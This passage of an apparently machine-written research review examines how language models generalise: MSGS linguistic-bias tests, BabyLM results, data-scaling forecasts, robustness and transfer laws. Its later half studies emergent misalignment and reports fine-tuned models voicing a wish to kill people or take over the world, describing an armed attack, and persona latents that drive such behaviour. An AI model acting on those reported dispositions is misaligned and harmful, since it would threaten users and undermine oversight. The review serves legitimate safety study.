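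Passing a control is fairly weak evidence, though, because it shows only that a model can learn to use a feature from thousands of clear examples. The feature may still have been hard to find. The earlier work on extractability suggests that this difficulty matters, and more pretraining may just make the main verb easier to extract. "Representing" a feature and "preferring" it would then differ only in degree, and the gap between 100 million and 30 billion words of pretraining would measure how far a model has to go to get from one to the other.

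The preference also depended heavily on the surface feature. Most models chose the linguistic rule over sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but strongly preferred title capitals to any linguistic feature. When choosing between title capitals and an irregular past tense, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1% disambiguating examples to adopt the linguistic rule reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped relying on capitals but never adopted the linguistic rule. Any single figure for how much pretraining produces a "linguistic bias" therefore depends on the features tested.

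### What else changed at 30 billion words

The most striking result in MSGS, a preference for linguistic rules without any disambiguating examples, appears only in RoBERTa-base. That model differs from the other 12 in more than the amount of pretraining text. Its data also included news articles, other web pages and a collection of stories, and a different team trained it with different settings. It is also a single model, whereas MSGS tested three models for each smaller amount of text.

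Any of these differences could matter. For instance, news and web pages contain many headlines, so RoBERTa-base probably processed far more sentences in title case than a model trained on encyclopedia articles and novels. This alone might make it less likely to treat capitals as meaningful.

The smallest models also differ from the rest in network size. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) lists 45 million parameters for the models trained on 1 million words and 125 million for the others. The text sources and network size stay the same only between 10 million and 1 billion words. Within that range, more pretraining reduced the share of disambiguating examples needed from somewhere between 0.3% and 1% to somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3%. That is decent evidence that the amount of pretraining matters, but the effect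 is much smaller than it appears from the whole table.

Extending the series to 30 billion words with the same sources would have been hard. The Wikipedia and book collections used for BERT, which the researchers tried to recreate, together had about 3.3 billion tokens, so the researchers would have had to add other text or repeat the same text many times. A cleaner test would pretrain smaller models on random samples of RoBERTa-base's own training mixture.

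Having only one model at 30 billion words is also a problem, because models with the same amount of pretraining can differ a lot. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues first checked how well they could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure from the internal representations of the same 12 small models. On one measure, the average score rose steadily, from about 56 for the 1-million-word models to about 74 for the 1-billion-word ones. They then tested whether the models gave higher probability to grammatical continuations of sentences. On three of the six groups of tests, models with less pretraining did at least as well as those with more. Two of the 100-million-word models differed by 15 points on average, and one of them beat all three of the 1-billion-word models.

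More recent work has changed the contents of pretraining instead of only its amount. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for instance, found that disambiguating sentences in the first stage of training had a modest effect on a model's later choice of rule. A larger corpus will usually contain more such sentences, so part of an apparent effect of quantity may come from them.

### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

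MSGS reappeared in a contest to train language models on as many words as a child might hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023, which limited entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers kept MSGS hidden until two weeks before the results were due, so that entrants had little time to tune their models to it. For comparison, they tested two models pretrained on far more text. The table gives some of the official scores, along with results on BLiMP, a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

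| Model | Pretraining text | MSGS | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller version | 10 million words | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| OPT-125M, the organisers' baseline | 100 million words | 0.13 | 0.75 |

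These figures seem to contradict the original study. Every model in the table has a positive score, including one pretrained on 10 million words, and two of the small entries score far higher than Llama 2.

Part of the explanation is probably that the scores are on a different scale. ELC-BERT won both of the contest's text-only tracks. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), which presents the model, reports a linguistic bias score of −0.26 for the 100-million-word version, while the official score is 0.47. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), another entry, says the contest used five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. If the official score is an average over all 11, a model with perfect scores on the control tasks and no preference on the ambiguous ones would score 5/11, or about 0.45. If so, Llama 2 still leans towards surface rules,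 ELC-BERT has almost no preference, and only Contextualizer leans clearly towards linguistic rules.

This calculation is rough. If ELC-BERT scored perfectly on the controls and −0.26 on the ambiguous tasks, its official score would be 0.31, well below 0.47. Variation between fine-tuning runs might explain the difference, since the standard deviation of its bias score was 0.5. But a positive official score clearly can't be compared with the −1 to 1 scale of the original study.

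Charpentier and Samuel's figures support the distinction between having grammatical knowledge and preferring to use it. OPT-125M and LTG-BERT, both pretrained on the 100 million words, scored 75.3 and 85.8 on BLiMP, which tests grammatical knowledge. Their linguistic bias scores, which measure which rule a model prefers, were almost the same, at −0.44 and −0.42.

The contest also shows that "the amount of pretraining" can mean the amount of distinct text, the number of samples processed or the computation used. ELC-BERT trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, and Warstadt and colleagues calculate that it processed about as many training samples as BERT, from a dataset about 3% as large. Contextualizer combined chunks of text from different places, using each chunk 40 times, and did better than a model that went through the original samples 40 times. Neither model had more distinct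 text than the baseline. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes the next round, which used a test of world knowledge as the hidden task and did not list MSGS among the evaluations. The organisers found a strong relationship between average performance and the amount of computation used in training, even though everyone in a track had the same limit on text.

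### A 2019 forecast of the data needed for grammar

Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, estimated how much text a model would need to match people on verb agreement and similar constructions. They trained 125 LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The networks came in five sizes and were trained on 2 million to 80 million words of Wikipedia.

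The gains from more data were irregular. Accuracy improved between 2 and 10 million words, and again between 20 and 40 million, but not between 10 and 20 million or between 40 and 80 million. In "The authors laugh and have books", the networks often preferred "has", and going from 10 to 80 million words didn't help. The extra data did help with longer sentences of the same kind, such as "The authors know many different languages and have books". A network that had learned a general rule for such sentences wouldn't be expected to do worse on the short ones. The usual explanation, that the network loses track of the subject over a long distance, doesn't fit either, because it predicts more errors on the longer sentences.

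To extrapolate, van Schijndel and colleagues took the improvement between 20 and 40 million words and assumed that every further doubling would remove the same proportion of the remaining errors. If the error rate starts at e and each doubling removes a proportion r, then after n doublings it is

e × (1 − r)^n.

On this assumption, the networks would need more than 10 billion tokens to match people on any of the constructions where they still fell short, and trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy on most of them.

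Small changes in r make a large difference to such a forecast. Suppose a network trained on 40 million words has an error rate of 20%, compared with 5% for people. If each doubling of the training data removes 10% of the errors, the network needs about 13 doublings, or roughly 370 billion words, to match people. If each removes 20%, it needs about six, or 3 billion words. The researchers had to estimate r from a single doubling, and the doublings on either side of it showed no clear improvement.

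The forecast did badly for language models in general. Warstadt and colleagues found that the best model in the 2023 contest scored only about 3% below humans on BLiMP after training on at most 100 million words, a hundredth of the forecast's minimum. However, BLiMP is a different and broader test, and the top entries were BERT-type transformers, which use the words on both sides of a gap. Van Schijndel and colleagues had already noted that BERT did much better on agreement when it could use both sides, perhaps because that makes the task easier. The forecast might still hold for the LSTMs it was based on.

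They also concluded that learning grammar from realistic amounts of text would probably require explicit grammatical supervision or a stronger inductive bias than LSTMs and transformers have. The winning entry used no grammatical supervision. Its designers had changed the connections between layers in a transformer that already combined several improvements for small datasets, so the call for more data-efficient designs held up better than the numbers. Some errors do persist at this scale. In the 2026 study, a model came to prefer certain ungrammatical sentences early in its 100 million words of training and kept preferring them.

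### Comparing models at equal in-distribution scores

MSGS uses artificial tasks with two known rules. For ordinary datasets, researchers usually don't know which rules a model could learn, so they measure how well it does on related data from other sources. They often hope that a model that learns a task from fewer examples will also do better on that data, since it has had less chance to pick up the quirks of one dataset.

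In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that need fewer training examples to reach a given in-distribution score (those with higher sample efficiency) also do better out of distribution. Of two models with the same in-distribution score, the one with the higher out-of-distribution score has higher effective robustness. The researchers matched in-distribution scores because a model that does better on its own dataset usually does better on others too, and they wanted to measure any advantage beyond that.

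Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, write effective robustness as a difference. In slightly changed notation, it is

ρ = acc_out − b(acc_in),

where acc_in and acc_out are a model's accuracies on the two kinds of data, and b is the usual relationship between them, fitted to many ordinary models. To take an invented case, suppose models with 80% in-distribution accuracy typically get 65% elsewhere, and models with 90% typically get 78%. A model with scores of 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 5 points. One with 90% and 78% has none, although it is more accurate on both datasets.

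It is difficult to train two models to exactly the same score, so Liu and colleagues trained each model on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results. They tuned the training settings separately for every sample size, because settings that suit a large dataset can make a model look inefficient on a small one. The study covered 14 datasets in natural language inference, sentiment analysis and question answering. It tested three changes that usually improve sample efficiency: fine-tuning with a prompt in ordinary language, using a larger pretrained model, and pretraining on more text (10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens).

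### When efficiency rises and robustness doesn't

Averaged over the out-of-distribution datasets, the results were as follows.

| Change | Natural language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in ordinary language | Both rise, but only below about 1,000 examples | Both rise, but only below about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Only efficiency rises | Both rise | Only efficiency rises |
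| More pretraining text | Both rise | Both rise | Only efficiency rises |

With more pretraining, models learned question answering from fewer examples, but they did no better on other question datasets than their in-distribution scores would predict. These results give no support for treating quick learning as a sign that a model has found the intended rule.

Some individual results differed from the averages. More pretraining did improve robustness on BioASQ, a set of medical questions. And when the researchers trained models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on whole reviews, larger models had lower effective robustness, because they did better on the sentences but no better on the reviews. Liu and colleagues think this is because a larger pretrained model is no better at handling inputs much longer than those it was fine-tuned on. Similarly, the network that couldn't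 repeat a disc nine times had a rule that worked only within the range of its training data.

Low effective robustness doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. The new datasets differ from the old ones in vocabulary, topic, length and style all at once, so a model that consistently follows a wrong rule and one that matches familiar phrases could lose the same number of points.

The amount of fine-tuning also affects robustness. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Most fine-tuned models followed the same trend whatever their size or design. Models given only a prompt, with or without examples, were more robust. For GPT-type models fine-tuned with a prompt, effective robustness fell as the number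 of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model that learned from examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

The extra fine-tuning seems to have taught the models things that hold only in SQuAD. But using fewer task examples may not always make models more robust. Liu and colleagues found that models given no task examples were no more robust than prompt-tuned ones on language inference and sentiment tasks.

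Andreassen and colleagues found a similar loss in image classifiers, and were better able to isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data. They pretrained models on random fractions of one large Google image collection, so the source stayed the same as the amount grew. They then fine-tuned the models on small pictures of objects and measured effective robustness after each pass through the pictures. The highest effective robustness a model reached during fine-tuning increased with the amount of pretraining data, then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because every model had the same number of training steps, regardless of the number of images.

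This robustness grew during fine-tuning, peaked, and was mostly gone by the end, even while accuracy on both old and new images was still rising. On some harder image collections, part of it survived. Models without pretraining never had it. A comparison made only after fine-tuning could therefore miss most of what pretraining had contributed, and two researchers who stopped fine-tuning at different points could reach opposite conclusions about the same pretrained model.

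### Effective data transferred

If pretraining replaces some of the fine-tuning data that a model would otherwise need, it should be possible to say how much. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this for models that learn to predict code in the programming language Python. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a given amount of Python, then asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would need to do equally well without pretraining. They call this additional amount the effective data transferred. When fine-tuning data are scarce, it closely follows

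D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. The constants depend on the pretraining text.

| Pretraining text | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half natural language, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

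Take two models with 100 million parameters and fine-tune each on 1 million characters of Python. For the model pretrained only on natural language,

D_T = 19,000 × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁸)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 1,096 ≈ 250 million characters.

For the model whose pretraining included code, the same calculation gives about 870 million. Both models were fine-tuned on the same number of characters, but the one pretrained on code performs as if it had trained on about three and a half times as much Python as the other.

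If the natural-language model is given ten times as much Python, 10 million characters, its effective data transferred rises only to about 380 million, because α is small. Even with the 10 million added, its total is less than half that of the other model, which had only 1 million characters of Python. Someone who looked only at the amounts of fine-tuning data might conclude that the first model learned slowly and had to memorise Python, when the main difference was that the second had already trained on other programming languages.

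Size has a similar effect, because a model with ten times as many parameters gets about 2.4 times as much effective data from the same pretraining and fine-tuning text. If a small model and a large model respond differently to the same 100 disambiguating examples, the difference therefore reflects at least three things: how strongly each model prefers the wrong rule, how relevant its pretraining was, and how large it is.

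The formula can't correct for all this. It measures how well a model predicts Python on average, and two rules that fit the data equally well produce the same average. Two models with equal amounts of effective data could still follow different rules on the rare inputs where the rules give different predictions. The formula also covers only transformers fine-tuned on small amounts of Python, and Hernandez and colleagues say it's unclear whether it would extend to supervised learning, which most of the inoculation experiments used.

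They varied the kind of pretraining text, not how much of it there was. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the amount, in a formula for the prediction error (the loss) after pretraining on p − 1 tokens and fine-tuning on f examples:

L = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E.

G, A, E, α and β are constants to be fitted, and these exponents are not the same as the ones above. To find how many examples a model without pretraining would need for the same loss, set p to 1 and solve for f. Pretraining turns out to multiply the fine-tuning data by

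((G + A) / (G + A × p^(−α)))^(1/β).

As p grows, this factor approaches a ceiling that depends on G, A and β. If G is large compared with A, no amount of pretraining text will help much with the task. The factor in this formula does not depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, whereas in Hernandez and colleagues' formula it shrinks as that number grows. The two formulas would therefore adjust a model's fine-tuning count by different amounts, and the difference would grow with the size of the fine-tuning set.

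Pretraining can even hurt performance. When Hernandez and colleagues gave their smallest models plenty of Python, those trained from scratch did better than the pretrained ones, which failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. The researchers call this ossification and compare pretraining in such cases to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering. They observed it only in small models with a great deal of fine-tuning data, and didn't check whether better training settings would prevent it. But ossification is another reason a pretrained model might keep making the same errors after researchers add examples, since its parameters may have become hard to change, whatever rule it follows.

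## Narrow fine-tuning of large models

The experiments described so far used tasks with right answers, and researchers could list the rules a model might have followed. Since 2025, researchers have studied a less tidy case called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand bad examples of one kind, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They disagree about what the model has learned. It may follow a general rule, such as "harm the user", that fits the examples but applies far beyond them, which would be misgeneralisation. Or the bad behaviour may spread to inputs that resemble the training examples and fade as the resemblance weakens, which would be closer to shallow pattern matching.

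### From insecure code to threats of violence

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o on a coding dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, answered with code that has security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave answers to unrelated questions in which it expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

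How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

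Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect appeared in neither control. The educational answers still contain security flaws, so learning to write flawed code isn't enough to cause the effect. Hiding a flaw in someone's program suggests that the writer is malicious, and the educational framing removes that suggestion. This favours the explanation that the model learns a general rule about behaviour. But the framing also makes the training requests less like ordinary questions, and that weaker resemblance could explain the result too.

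Control models fine-tuned on good answers matter because any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets of answers produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted set produced more. The upvoted answers are unlikely to have taught the models a rule about causing harm, so some of the misbehaviour in these experiments may just result from weakened safety training.

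### Why a model might learn the broader rule

Every example in the insecure-code dataset fits two rules, "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm whoever is asking", so which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

Soligo and colleagues compared a broad and a narrow solution of this kind in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, the broad solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, add that a model could learn the narrow behaviour alone if training also penalised it for departing from the original model's output probabilities. Training seems to favour the more efficient of two solutions, as in Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking.

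Fine-tuning on harmless content can also cause a broad shift. Paulo and colleagues mention a case from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they were living in it, even outside the context of the fine-tuning. Such a coherent change would be easier to explain if the models had inferred a setting or speaker than if they had relied on resemblance between individual questions.

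### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a general mechanism inside the model. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer in every subject, but not after training on correct answers.

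Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training gave the model a higher score when its own answer was wrong, without showing it any bad answers to imitate. They argue that a signal with so little information could produce broad misalignment only if misalignment was easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represented something like it. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes referred to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

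"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to find what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into components called latents, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. The researchers took the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning, and tested which of them affected behaviour. The latent with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

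They suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on narrow bad answers strengthens a bad character because this makes those answers more probable, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found an "assistant persona" latent that works the other way. Its activity fell more than any other latent's in misaligned models, and strengthening it again brought their misalignment below 1%.

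In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found shared mechanisms in smaller open models. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the model's activations towards misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. When they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sport. Replacing random heads had much less effect, although this test used only nine prompts.

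These interventions are good evidence that a few internal components influence behaviour on many subjects, but weaker evidence for a single rule. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of latents and produced different kinds of misbehaviour. For instance, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give more bad advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, and similarly found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

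### Reversing the effect with good examples

If the model has switched to a general rule, a few good examples on any subject might switch it back. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which has little in common with code, reduced them to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The narrow habit and the broad misalignment were therefore partly separable, which is hard to explain if the misalignment is only the habit spreading to similar inputs.

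However, rapid recovery can have a more superficial cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on good and bad financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and further bad advice then failed to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Good and bad examples in an inoculation test should therefore match in length and style. Otherwise, the model may be responding to those differences.

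### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misbehaviour is ordinary generalisation and that they can predict it before fine-tuning begins. They run the original model on a test prompt x and record its activations at the last token, h(x), in one of the layers. They do the same for all the training prompts and take the average, c. The distance of the test prompt from the training data is

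d(x) = 1 − (h(x) · c) / (‖h(x)‖ × ‖c‖),

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers and c was (1, 0), a prompt at (0.8, 0.6) would have a distance of 0.2, and a prompt at (0, 1) a distance of 1.

The researchers used 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data, and had another model score the answers for "evilness". In all 12, the models behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score fell with every step away. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

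This relationship is strong, but it probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same trend. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions, also from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

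How open-ended the prompts were may also explain part of the trend. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This wasn't a clear problem for insecure code.

Li and colleagues then changed the form of the training data but kept its content. For instance, they rewrote bad medical advice as short programs that return the advice, and insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. Training on the code versions produced less misalignment in every case, with an average decrease of 52.5%. If the models had learned a rule about harming people, the format should have mattered less.

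Li and colleagues also questioned whether misaligned models share an internal direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shared a direction in their activations, with similarities mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. Li and colleagues found the same for datasets written as advice or chat. In one Qwen model, the direction for harmful medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 to the direction for odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only 0.46 to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. In the open model Olmo, the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the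 medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

This limits the earlier evidence for a shared mechanism, since all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consisted of advice. A latent and a direction averaged over many answers are different measurements, so this doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona latent was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including the one trained on code.

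### Does distance exclude a general rule?

Li and colleagues think their results rebut the persona explanation. As a check, they told the original models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers in the prompt, and found that, on average, distance no longer predicted misbehaviour in the same way. But the correlation varied a lot between models. With the evil instruction, it was −0.66 in Olmo, about as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Google's Gemma. An instruction to be evil may also work differently from a character learned in training.

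Distance from the training data predicts where misbehaviour appears, but not what form it takes. A model trained on insecure code completed a sentence about betrayal by describing an armed attack, not by writing insecure code. No training example had shown such an attack, so the model must have drawn that content from something more general than the examples.

A general rule could produce the same trend. Suppose a model has learned to give harmful advice whenever someone asks for advice. Some prompts fit that condition better than others, and the best fits will tend to lie closest to the training data. A large model's activations also reflect a prompt's meaning and the request in it, so two prompts can be close without sharing surface features.

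In Qin and colleagues' small networks, a similar decline with distance disappeared once the training sentences were more varied. A comparable test would be to fine-tune models on bad examples from more and more subjects and formats. If the distance trend flattened, that would be evidence that the models had learned a general rule.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues fits neither explanation well. They added random tokens to the ends of eight questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged, and averaged the scores of 30 answers to each version. The scores for versions of the same question still differed by more than 50 points out of 100. A model that consistently followed one rule wouldn't react this way to random tokens. But distance from the training data didn't predict the differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores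 on other prompts predicted the differences better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

### Same task, different topic

Test prompts can resemble the training data in topic or in task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of resemblance separately. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, then tested it on all 12. Misbehaviour generally spread more to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, after training on bad medical tutoring, a model would be more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text.

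If the model were only matching topic words, the spread would depend more on topic than on task, so this result is evidence against the shallowest version of the resemblance account. A learned rule such as "always harm the user" also fits the result poorly, unless some tasks offer fewer chances to do harm. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for a harmful answer did produce more of them. To remove this difference, they built an artificial dataset in which every task had two equally sensible answers, and arbitrarily labelled one of them "misaligned". The spread still depended more on task similarity than on topic similarity.

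Because the data was artificial, the researchers could also control pretraining. Misalignment spread further on tasks that the model had already learned well, although they compared only six tasks. Raising the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other topics on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. So the same fine-tuning examples can have different effects depending on pretraining, much as the effective data transferred depends on the pretraining text.

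### Fewer examples or fewer updates

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can make a model misaligned. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice in a single pass, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole set, while training on 1% (59 examples) produced little.

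A smaller dataset also means fewer updates to the model's parameters, so this result doesn't show that 59 examples contain too little information. With 16 examples per update, 5,900 examples give 369 updates and 59 give four. The researchers also increased the learning rate (the size of each update) gradually over the first ten updates. If they kept that schedule for the shortest runs, those runs ended before the learning rate reached its full value.

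The researchers then repeated the small sets until the number of updates matched that of the full run. They had already estimated each example's influence on misaligned answers by comparing the parameter changes that training on it would produce with those that would make such answers more likely. Repeating the 59 most influential examples recovered most of the misalignment, while repeating the 59 least influential barely raised it. Repeated passes can therefore replace distinct examples, but only if the repeated examples are influential. Not every extra example adds to the effect, since misalignment rose from 45% to almost 55% when the researchers removed the least influential 20% of the full dataset.

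The other examples in the dataset also matter. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. For health, 25% is 1,500 bad examples, about five times as many as Paulo and colleagues needed when all the examples were bad. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but good answers to similar questions are evidence against a rule like "harm the user" and could well delay misalignment. The toxic persona latent was more active even when only 5% of the answers were bad, a share too small to produce misaligned answers in the tests.

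Longer training can also undo a defence against misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes to selected latents during fine-tuning. The method kept misalignment down for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with continued training.

### Training loss and the timing of misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They trained models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and tested them at intervals. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last test before misalignment appeared. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that was after eight updates.

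Each model went through the data only once, so "overtrained" doesn't mean that it saw the same examples too many times. Later updates added both new examples and more training, and the experiment can't separate their effects. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on 128 examples per update and was not detectably misaligned by its eighth update, after 1,024 examples, while Olmo became detectably misaligned within 295 examples. The results are closer when measured in updates, since 295 examples gave Olmo about 18 updates.

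In an experiment with GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default value. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but lost 76.5% of its misalignment. The number of examples alone therefore did not determine how far the misbehaviour spread.

Zhang and colleagues found a closer link between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased steadily as the loss on the bad training examples fell. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for one that gave a low loss without misalignment, but found none. On their 320 questions, no run scored more than about two points out of 100 better than a run with a higher loss.

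The two studies measured learning differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a model can learn the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour. A model's loss can keep falling after it reaches the top score for writing insecure code, as it grows more confident. Misalignment could grow during that stage, in which case it would seem to appear late when compared with the task score but gradually when compared with the loss. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as safe until it differed by a statistically significant amount from a copy trained on secure code, so smaller changes may have begun earlier.

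The type of data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared, on average, after only 38.6% of the task learning, and stopping early never both avoided misalignment and kept 90% of the task performance.

### Model size and type of data

The studies disagree most clearly about model size.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Model size (parameters) | Result |
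|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | 4 to 671 billion | Consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Reckless medical advice | The same range | Misalignment in all 12 models |
| Askin and colleagues | Bad answers on medicine, finance and sport | 7 to 14 billion | Clear misalignment |
| Paulo and colleagues | Bad advice | 1 to 14 billion | Misalignment in every model |
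| Haseeb and Tahir | Bad advice | 3 billion | 27% to 35% of answers misaligned |

Differences in the type of data explain most of the disagreement. Small models readily become misaligned after training on bad advice, and the apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters applies only to insecure code. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that code has less effect than advice with the same content. Resemblance between the training data and the test questions could also account for the stronger effect of advice, since most of the questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code.

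Model size still correlated with the severity of misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, at 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. A larger model may learn the examples more thoroughly from the same data, or it may have a stronger tendency towards the broad rule, and the correlation can't show which. The threshold is also rough, because Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model with only two random seeds, and three of the 12 models became misaligned with one seed but not the other.

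## Finished models and the contents of their training data

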